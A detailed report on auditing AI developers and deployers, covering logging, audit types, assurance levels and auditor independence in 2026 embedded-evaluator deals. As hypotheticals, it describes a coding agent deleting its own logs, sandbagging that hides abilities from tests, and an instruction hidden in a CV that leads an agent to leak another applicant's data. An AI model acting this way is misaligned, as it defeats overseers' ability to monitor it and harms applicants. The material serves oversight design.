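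If two systems' clocks disagree, their logs can make it look as though someone broke a rule when they didn't. Suppose a recruiter opens an application at 10:02:10 and rejects it at 10:03:00. The document store's clock is right, so it records the opening at 10:02:10. The recruitment system's clock is 90 seconds slow, so it records the rejection at 10:01:30, and the recruiter seems to have broken the rule by rejecting the application before opening it. An error in the other direction could hide a real violation. Penhallow should synchronise all its clocks with one source and check them regularly. Its timestamps should also include the offset from universal time, because when Dutch clocks go back in October, every local time between two and three in the morning occurs twice.

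A complete log is of little use if nobody checks it. During discussion of BSI's proposal, Commission observers suggested that providers might not always have to transmit logs in real time and could store them in a "blackbox" for retrieval when needed. That seems sensible for logs sent to a regulator, but a company that treats its own logs this way will learn of a problem only after the harm. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its bioweapon classifiers weren't running on its contractors' conversations. A daily count of conversations without a classifier decision could have exposed the gap on the first day, provided the log had a field for that decision. People can read only a tiny share of the records, so software has to do most of the checking, and a named person must respond to its alerts.

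The most serious weakness is a log that the monitored system can alter. Larkfield's coding agent may have administrator rights on the machine where it works. If the log files are on the same machine, the agent could delete them, and any fingerprints stored beside them, just to free up disk space. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 allows logging components inside or outside the AI system, but Larkfield should put them outside for an agent with such broad permissions. A separate program should record each of the agent's tool calls before carrying it out. It should send the records to a store where the agent has no permissions and the program can add records but not change or delete them.

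People need similar limits. AESIA suggests having someone independent of the system's development and administration capture the records. At Larkfield, the engineers who run the coding agent should not be able to delete the records of its work.

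## Choosing the kind of audit and how deep it goes

Penhallow's logs would let an outsider check whether recruiters open applications before rejecting applicants. Whether the outsider would do so depends on what Penhallow hires them for, because firms sell quite different services as AI audits.

| Outside check | Question it answers | What it leaves unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Does the company manage its AI work as the standard requires? | How any particular model or product behaves |
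| SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 testing | Do the controls over the company's information systems work, and does a chosen AI agent withstand testing? | Agents, versions and tools outside the agreed scope |
| EU conformity assessment | Does a high-risk system meet the AI Act's requirements? | The company's other systems |
| External model evaluation | What can the model do, or what does it tend to do, under test? | Security, internal use, and whether anyone acts on the results |
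| Review of a developer's risk report | Does the evidence in the report support its conclusions? | Facts that the developer left out or didn't know |
| Audit of the whole company | Are the company's safety and security claims true, and do its practices meet the relevant standards? | Whatever the auditor doesn't sample and, in shallower audits, deliberate deception |

A report's title is a poor guide to which check someone carried out. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, an executive at the audit-software company Caseware explains that the company writes "evaluation report" because "assurance" is often a regulated term.

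### Certificates for companies and for agents

An auditor who certifies Penhallow under ISO/IEC 42001 would check that it has a process for assessing AI risks and that its staff applied it to the screening assistant. The auditor probably wouldn't plant errors in 200 summaries to see whether recruiters notice them.

The certificate's value also depends on the body that issues it. ISO (2025) published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of management systems in general. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes AI certification as a new market that needs specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff. Penhallow should therefore ask a certifier whether it meets ISO/IEC 42006. IEC (2025) classes this certification as "third-party conformity assessment", which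 is the correct term in standards, but the certificate doesn't replace the AI Act's conformity assessment, which concerns a particular high-risk system.

Companies that sell online services often have a SOC 2 report, for which a licensed accountant assesses the controls over their information systems against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA is now consulting on changes to those criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A SOC 2 examination might establish who can log in to Penhallow's servers, but it doesn't cover risks specific to AI agents, such as an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a CV.

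AIUC-1 is meant to fill that gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures AI agents, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, certification requires quarterly red-teaming, in which testers attack the agent, and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process from the viewpoint of Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited. A company seeking certification chooses which agents to submit. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the company close them, and tests the agent for faults such as invented facts, leaked data and unsafe use of tools. The auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

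In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines the two checks. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering is still being piloted, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

Calling AIUC-1 "comprehensive" seems too strong. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent. Vendors can therefore choose what to submit as an agent, and with which tools and data flows. He adds that documentation alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. Buyers should check that the certificate covers the agent, model version and tools they will use, and ask for the latest quarterly results.

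### When a company may assess itself

As the provider of an employment system, Penhallow assesses itself under the AI Act's procedure for internal control. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows that the assistant does too, and that the way it designed and monitors the assistant matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the result.

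The rule for biometric systems is stricter. Under Article 43, the provider of such a system can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, common specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body. Since Europe has barely begun to publish its AI standards, most of these providers would need a notified body today.

Self-assessment makes sense for a requirement that is easy to check, such as having instructions for use, but works much less well for one that depends on judgement. For example, the compliance officer who forgot to allow for outages in Penhallow's logging criterion will probably forget them again when he assesses the system against it.

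### What evaluators and report reviewers can miss

An outside evaluator who finds that 33 percent of novices complete Larkfield's laboratory task with the model's help still doesn't know whether Larkfield then strengthened its safeguards, as its own rule requires. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of frontier AI as of December 2025 and found that they focused much more on models than on how companies manage risk. Most also covered a single point in time, so companies could make them obsolete by updating their systems.

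A reviewer of a risk report can judge whether the developer's reasoning holds. METR has done this for Anthropic and disagreed with the company about whether its models may have crossed an early warning threshold. But a reviewer who works only from the report can't easily find what it omits, such as the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, which Anthropic hadn't noticed.

Large developers combine several of these checks. Anthropic lists an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, model evaluations by METR and two government institutes, and outside review of its risk reports. Several checks are better than one, but they may all miss the same thing. At the end of 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that outside checks covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. The checks also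 largely left out developers' internal use of models before release.

### True findings that mislead

Suppose an auditor tests Larkfield's public model for three weeks and correctly finds that it refuses dangerous requests. If Larkfield's board concludes from this that the company's risks are under control, it is judging the whole company from a finding about one part of it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

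Auditors may examine only the most visible or best-behaved system, an error known as portfolio blindness. Larkfield's public model runs behind filters, while the stronger version that writes code for the company's engineers may have administrator rights on company machines. A favourable report on the public model would not show whether the coding agent could delete its own logs.

Configuration drift makes an audit finding out of date even when the model stays the same. Suppose an auditor tests Penhallow's assistant while the check for unsupported statements is running, and finds that 40 summaries a month contain an invented disqualifying fact. In June an engineer turns the check off because it also blocks true statements. The number rises to 200 a month, even though the model is still the one named in the audit report.

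Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system. Say Penhallow has one component that reads CVs but can't send anything, and another that sends emails but takes instructions only from Penhallow's own software. Both pass their tests, but once engineers connect them, an applicant can hide an instruction in a CV, the first component may pass it on, and the second may email him somebody else's application. Testing a component alone can also exaggerate the danger, because strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the risk low.

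The fourth error is to take strong product security as evidence of strong internal security. Larkfield's customers have to log in, and its software blocks anyone who sends too many requests. But the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may be on a research server that one stolen password can open. A thief could then run the model without the filters that the auditor tested. At least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

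Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to make the company the main unit of analysis and to examine its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Examining the hardware can reveal activities that nobody mentioned. If Larkfield's declared projects account for only 70 percent of the computing it used last year, an auditor should ask about the other 30 percent.

### How much the auditor can see

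Auditors divide access to a model into three broad kinds. The claims below are invented examples:

| Access | What the auditor can do | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers | "The model wrote working attack code in 12 of our 100 attempts" | "The model can't write working attack code" |
| Grey-box | Also see some of the model's internal activity | "In these tests we found no internal sign that the model was underperforming on purpose" | "A thief who retrained the model couldn't make it more dangerous" |
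| White-box | Inspect all the weights and internal activity, and retrain the model | "Two weeks of retraining didn't bring the model above the threshold" | "Larkfield has no other model above the threshold" |

A black-box test can prove that a model has an ability, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks one, since sandbagging or poor elicitation can hide an ability. Even white-box access to one model reveals nothing about other models that the auditor has not been told about. To learn about those, the auditor needs computing records, decision logs and interviews with staff.

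The boundaries between kinds of audit are loose in practice. The lowest level that Brundage and colleagues propose counts as black-box, but the auditor can still see the model's written reasoning and its scores for possible next words, and can turn off some filters. Readers of an audit should therefore look for a list of what the auditor saw instead of relying on the label.

Developers have good reason to limit access, since a thief could also steal the weights from an auditor's laptop. An auditor can instead work at the developer's offices, on a device the developer supplies and monitors. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have also tested a secure computing environment designed to protect both sides' secrets, but so far only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

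### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on access, time and effort. The level describes how confident a reader can be in the auditor's conclusion, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
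| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system; written statements and some internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming; interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; unredacted safety cases; decision records; samples of logs; computing records | Repeating some of the company's own evaluations; extensive red-teaming; checking that the audited model is the deployed one; interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
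| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen; searches for undisclosed training | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; full access for several independent teams | Hardware checks, including destructive tests of samples; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

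An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. She can find obvious gaps between a policy and the documents behind it, but probably not a gap between the documents and what staff do. Brundage and colleagues admit that some professions wouldn't call this an audit, but they include it because it provides more evidence than self-assessment. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

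At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence she has checked directly. Suppose Larkfield ran 40 internal evaluations and reported only the most flattering run for 4 of them. If the auditor picks 10 at random to repeat, the chance that she misses all 4 is:

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

She therefore has about a 70 percent chance of picking at least one. With a sample of 20, the chance rises to about 95 percent. She also has to recognise the problem when she repeats the test, and she can't sample evaluations that Larkfield never told her about. AAL-2 can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but it can't rule out a hidden training run or sophisticated fraud.

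AAL-3 should detect most concealment, but a company could still fool an auditor by tampering with the monitoring itself. AAL-4 is for situations where the parties assume others will try to cheat, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. This is partly because auditors can already perform AAL-1, while AAL-2 mostly needs better procedures for protecting secrets and more standardised methods, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 need research. They also weigh the greater confidence that higher levels provide against their cost. With what they call very high uncertainty, they estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. The extra cost is easiest to justify where a mistaken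 audit would do the most damage.

The recommendation is sensible, but a single scale can hide that an audit was thorough in some respects and limited in others. A two-week audit with white-box access and a year-long audit with black-box access don't fit neatly at any level. An audit report should state the duration, access and methods separately, as well as the level.

### What internal auditors add

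Yearly audits can also be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three releases could pass between outside audits.

An internal audit function can cover the time in between. Its staff examine how the company manages risk and report directly to the board, which makes it harder for the executives whose work they check to suppress a finding. They are supposed to have unrestricted access to internal information, and they know where to look. At Larkfield, an internal auditor could check every month that the filters run on all routes to the model, including the one for contractors.

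How often to repeat an audit depends on its subject. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because users discover new ways around its safeguards. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who may approve a release last longest. Larkfield might therefore test its filters continuously but review its board committee once a year.

Internal auditors can't replace outsiders, because the company they examine pays their salaries and decides what becomes public. They may also be used to practices that would alarm a newcomer. Gomez and colleagues discuss a mixed arrangement in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. This adds expertise while keeping the most sensitive information with a few people, but the specialists still work for the board. Customers and regulators need a conclusion from someone who can report problems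 without the company's approval. Outside auditors can still save time by using the internal auditors' records, as long as they recheck a sample.

### An audit for each company

Deep audits can be too expensive for small firms. A $1 million audit costs Larkfield 0.05 percent of its annual revenue, but it would cost a company with $5 million in revenue a fifth of that revenue. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that if assurance becomes too expensive for smaller developers, part of the market will go unchecked, and she argues that requirements should match the risks. She runs an audit firm and so gains from wider demand for audits, but her argument is right. Most small firms use AI in ways that can't cause a catastrophe, and they can buy a narrow audit of the one system that could hurt people.

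Matching an audit's depth to risk won't always favour small firms. A start-up with few customers may train a model as dangerous as Larkfield's, and its size would then be a poor reason for a shallow audit. A company that can pay for more than 10^26 operations of training can probably also afford to pay an auditor $1 million.

Larkfield should choose an AAL-2 audit of the whole company. It already uses a stronger model internally than it sells, and many of its most serious risks involve security and internal decisions. The auditor should repeat a sample of Larkfield's evaluations, examine the coding agent's permissions and logs, and check what happened after the 33 percent result. Larkfield can include in this work the compliance audit that Illinois will require from 2028, but that audit alone would be too narrow.

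An AAL-1 audit of the public model might save $500,000, but it would probably miss the coding agent, and the auditor would have to accept Larkfield's word that it had strengthened the safeguards. If Larkfield had only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, nobody outside Larkfield would have tested the model.

Penhallow doesn't need an AAL audit, since Brundage and colleagues designed the scale for frontier developers. It has to complete its conformity assessment by December 2027, and it should also hire an outsider to audit the assistant together with the recruiters who use it. The auditor would insert invented facts into summaries and remove foreign degrees from them, compare the logs with a sample of rejections, and look for differences between groups of applicants. At an assumed 15 days and €1,200 a day, this would cost €18,000.

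Self-assessment alone would be cheaper, but the people who overlooked the omitted degrees would be checking their own work. An evaluation of Larkfield's model wouldn't cover Penhallow's instructions or its recruiters. AIUC-1 testing could find invented facts and hidden instructions, and would become more useful if Penhallow let the assistant send emails. But unless Penhallow extended the scope to its recruiters, the testers wouldn't learn how many applications the recruiters reject without opening.

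## Securing the auditor's independence and right to publish

Larkfield will pay about $1 million to an auditor that would probably like to be hired again next year. Larkfield also controls the documents, machines and staff that the auditor needs. Before any work starts, the two should agree who can widen the audit, what the auditor may publish, and what happens if they have a dispute. An auditor that has already found something embarrassing will be in a weak position to negotiate the right to publish it.

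Outsiders used to see little of such contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) included excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish their work, and the terms of the agreements were confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The agreements of autumn 2026 are more public and show which terms the two sides dispute.

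### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with "employee-like" access. The industry calls these outsiders embedded evaluators. Within days, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for the arrangement, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

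On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) sets out the METR terms. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks.

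OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
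|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six researchers | Six people for four months | On-site staff for six weeks |
| Access | Laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce also can't publish results on internal-only models |
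| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether it considers them justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's other two assessors have different roles. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal activity of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

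### Who selects and pays

A company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Suppose Larkfield's auditor expects a 90 percent chance of being rehired after a favourable report and a 50 percent chance after a critical one. With a yearly fee of $1 million, a critical report costs the auditor, on average:

(0.9 − 0.5) × $1 million = $400,000

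OpenAI's 2025 terms offered all outside assessors payment that did not depend on their results. Such terms rule out a bonus for favorable findings, but the $400,000 at stake would remain, because it comes from next year's contract. Larkfield can reduce it by appointing the auditor for a fixed three years, so that a critical report in the first year doesn't endanger the second year's fee. A board committee should make the appointment. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already requires US-listed companies to have a committee of independent directors choose their financial auditor.

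Some evaluators refuse payment. Transluce takes none from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which makes it far less dependent on any one developer than a firm that relies on fees. Accenture, by contrast, is paid for its evaluations. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said this was not how evaluation should work, The Next Web reported.

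Unpaid evaluators still depend on the developer for future access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027, but haven't finalised the details. Transluce could lose that work if it quarrels with OpenAI, however scrupulous its staff are. Donors can also have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, complains that the evaluators' own independence standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk.

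The cleanest solution is for developers to pay into a common fund and for someone else to assign the auditors and pay them from it. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under a package of reforms that included this one. Larkfield can't create such a fund alone, so the best it can do for now is have its board appoint the auditor for three years.

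### Shares, past employers and job offers

An auditor who owns Larkfield shares loses money if the report is unfavorable. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A stake in a competitor gives the auditor a reason to be too harsh, and contracts are less likely to cover that conflict.

The main standard in this field is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose any ownership stake held in them by a competitor of the company they are assessing, but Bak-Coleman points out that it doesn't expressly bar such a competitor from controlling the evaluator. He cites Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI and took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require only that it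 be disclosed. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The two American heart associations that write clinical guidelines have a stricter rule, which lets a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected.

AEF-1's employment question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses people who left last month or hope to start next month. One of METR's evaluators was in talks about a job at Anthropic during the assessment that METR published in November, and the checklist still recorded "No". Readers could learn of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which Bak-Coleman links to. Scientific journals usually ask about past years as well, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months.

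Barring everyone who has worked for a developer in the past four years would be a mistake. Many of the people who understand how frontier developers train their models learned it by working for one, and the ban would exclude some of the best auditors. Current job talks are easier to deal with because the person can choose between the job and the audit. Larkfield's contract could require the auditor's staff to disclose any work for a developer in the past four years, keep those who left Larkfield within the past two years away from the findings, and prohibit job talks until a year after the report. Sarbanes-Oxley similarly bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

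The auditor shouldn't sell Larkfield other services either. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost it both fees. An AI auditor that helped design Larkfield's filters would also be assessing its own work.

### Scope, records and conversations

A developer can get a favourable report without influencing any findings by excluding problem areas from the audit's scope. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes its access to OpenAI as "scoped". In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said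 the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. Good behaviour in one part of a model's training is weak evidence of how it behaved in the rest.

Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In return, Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. This is a useful minimum because it gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse. Larkfield could go further and let the auditor spend 20 percent of its hours on anything it considers relevant to the company's safety claims. If the auditor discovered a second coding agent while examining the first, it could then investigate the second without waiting for permission.

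Access to staff matters just as much, since they know which documents are out of date. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only to employees the company has approved in advance. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches it, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But an engineer with something awkward to report will hesitate if the company learns of the conversation beforehand.

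Apollo also can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose a Larkfield engineer tells the auditor that the filters don't run on the contractors' route to the model. Under a similar rule, the auditor could publish this after confirming it in the logs. If the logs were out of scope, the auditor would need Larkfield to confirm the statement in writing.

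The rule reasonably guards against engineers' mistakes and gossip, but it leaves the company to confirm the claims that would hurt it most. It helps that Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to attest and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Larkfield's contract should add a deadline for confirmation, say ten working days, after which the auditor may publish the claim as unconfirmed. It should also let any employee speak to the auditor in confidence.

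#### Does OpenAI's programme keep its promise?

Critics compare these terms with Altman's pledge of 12 September. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but agrees it falls short of the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge.

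OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It has given outsiders access to training records and internal monitoring that few of them had seen before, and a pilot is a sensible way to begin. But this still isn't what Altman promised, because an employee doesn't need to consult the company before talking to a colleague.

### Redaction and the right to publish

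Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let evaluators decide what to publish. Amodei wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (2026) cites two people who said both companies privately sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

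Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over evaluators' publications until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications. New evaluators need Anthropic to approve their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

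Some of this secrecy is justified. Anthropic argues that safety information can help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its infrastructure, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But trade secrets and safety evidence overlap. If Larkfield's model now does half of the company's research, details of how it does so would be useful both to a competitor and to anyone trying to judge whether the company is losing control of the model.

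Banning evaluators from working at two developers at once would protect secrets, but it could also keep evaluators from noticing that one developer lacks a safeguard the other considers basic. Because so few people are qualified, a ban could also leave some developers with no good evaluators.

Anthropic's right to sign off on new firms' reports is harder to defend. Inexperienced evaluators make mistakes, but the company can correct those by commenting on a draft. Sign-off lets it block the report altogether, when an evaluator most needs to show that it can be critical.

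#### What redaction does to a report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redaction can keep important evidence from readers. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. It isn't clear whether those categories applied to this assessment. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

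METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redactions, because readers know roughly where the gaps are. But they still have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

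Redaction can also bias a report even when every cut is defensible and nobody lies. Suppose an auditor has ten pieces of evidence about Larkfield's coding agent, five reassuring and five worrying. The reassuring ones come from standard tests that Larkfield is happy to publish, while the worrying ones come from internal projects that competitors would like to read about. If Larkfield removes four of the worrying ones as trade secrets, the public sees five reassuring pieces of evidence and only one worrying one.

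Larkfield's contract should therefore list the categories it can redact, as Anthropic's agreement with METR does, and let the auditor state whether each redaction was justified and which conclusion the missing evidence supported. Someone outside management should read the unredacted report. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but it belongs to the organisation being audited, so a regulator would be a better recipient.

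METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used a stricter arrangement, in which the companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could disclose it. The restriction on Transluce is worse in one respect, because it bars Transluce from publishing any results on internal-only models, however harmless the details. These may be a company's most capable models.

Any delay before publication also needs a limit. One of OpenAI's seven principles for assessors is to allow time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use the next day, but without a deadline, a developer can block a report by never finishing the repair. Thirty working days is a reasonable default, with a longer delay only for details that would help an attacker.

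Penhallow's auditor has less need to publish, since few people outside the company would read the report. But the auditor should deliver its findings to the company's directors as well as the recruitment manager who hired it, because the manager may have chosen the assistant.

### Disputes and early endings

If Larkfield and its auditor disagree about a redaction and the contract is silent, Larkfield can usually get its way by delaying. Transluce's disputes go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly. It can therefore appeal past an uncooperative manager, but nobody independent of OpenAI decides the dispute. Larkfield could name an outside arbitrator who is cleared to see its documents and must rule within two weeks.

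A developer might also end the contract when the auditor is close to a damaging finding. Most contracts need to allow early termination, for example if the auditor leaks documents. To discourage misuse, Larkfield should owe the full fee if it ends the audit without proving a breach by the auditor. The auditor should keep its working papers and be free to announce that the audit ended early and why. It should also be free to publish its findings so far, under the same redaction rules.

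### What the Code and Illinois add

For developers that sign it, the EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk they test and experience in testing models. Evaluators must also protect their own systems against intruders and agree to keep commercial secrets.

A signatory that finds no qualified auditor can go without one, but only if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easy to abuse, since a developer that offers a tiny budget and no right to publish may well find no auditor willing to accept. The AI Office should ask to see the terms offered before it accepts that no qualified auditor was available.

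The Code gives researchers who study a model after its release a stronger right to publish. Signatories must not retaliate against them for good-faith testing and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Larkfield's auditor will see far more than these researchers do, so its contract needs to give it an equivalent right.

Illinois will require a yearly independent audit, but Larkfield shouldn't copy that audit's narrow scope into the contract, because the auditor would then have no right to examine incident reporting, for example. One contract with a single set of access rights can cover both the statutory audit and the wider one, and it should identify which findings belong in the Illinois report.

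### Who supervises the auditors

Even an auditor with good terms and full access may be careless, and Larkfield's customers can't easily tell. The White House Accord doesn't help them because, as Desai points out, it calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

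Schellman and A-LIGN would both benefit from qualification rules modelled on the accounting profession, which could shut out non-profits like METR that know more about frontier models. The gap Desai describes is still real, and she accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals bring different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified for everything.

The obvious precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for their work, inspects a selection of their audits and can fine or ban them. An equivalent body for AI could use the working papers from Larkfield's audit to check whether the auditor repeated the evaluations it claimed to have repeated. Such inspections are the best way to catch careless work, but they require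 agreed standards and staff who understand the models, both of which are scarce in AI.

Such a body would also need protection from politicians. The Commerce Department already has a centre that tests advanced models. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes a November story in which the Associated Press said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An auditor whose supervisor answers to the president's staff may find it hard to criticise a company the president likes, or to clear one he dislikes.

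Accreditation would be quicker. A recognised body would check an audit firm's competence, procedures and impartiality before the firm took on clients, and repeat the check every few years. This would exclude firms that know nothing about AI, but it wouldn't show whether a particular audit was done well.

A federal discussion draft and bills in New York would go further by relying on private verification organisations licensed by the government. Developers would presumably still choose among them, so the licensing authority would have to watch for organisations that attract clients by being lenient, and be willing to revoke their licences. In the draft federal bill that Politico published in October 2026, Anthropic preferred not to require licences for evaluators. METR and Apollo could then start work immediately, but so could anyone else claiming to be an evaluator. None of these proposals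 had become law by early December.

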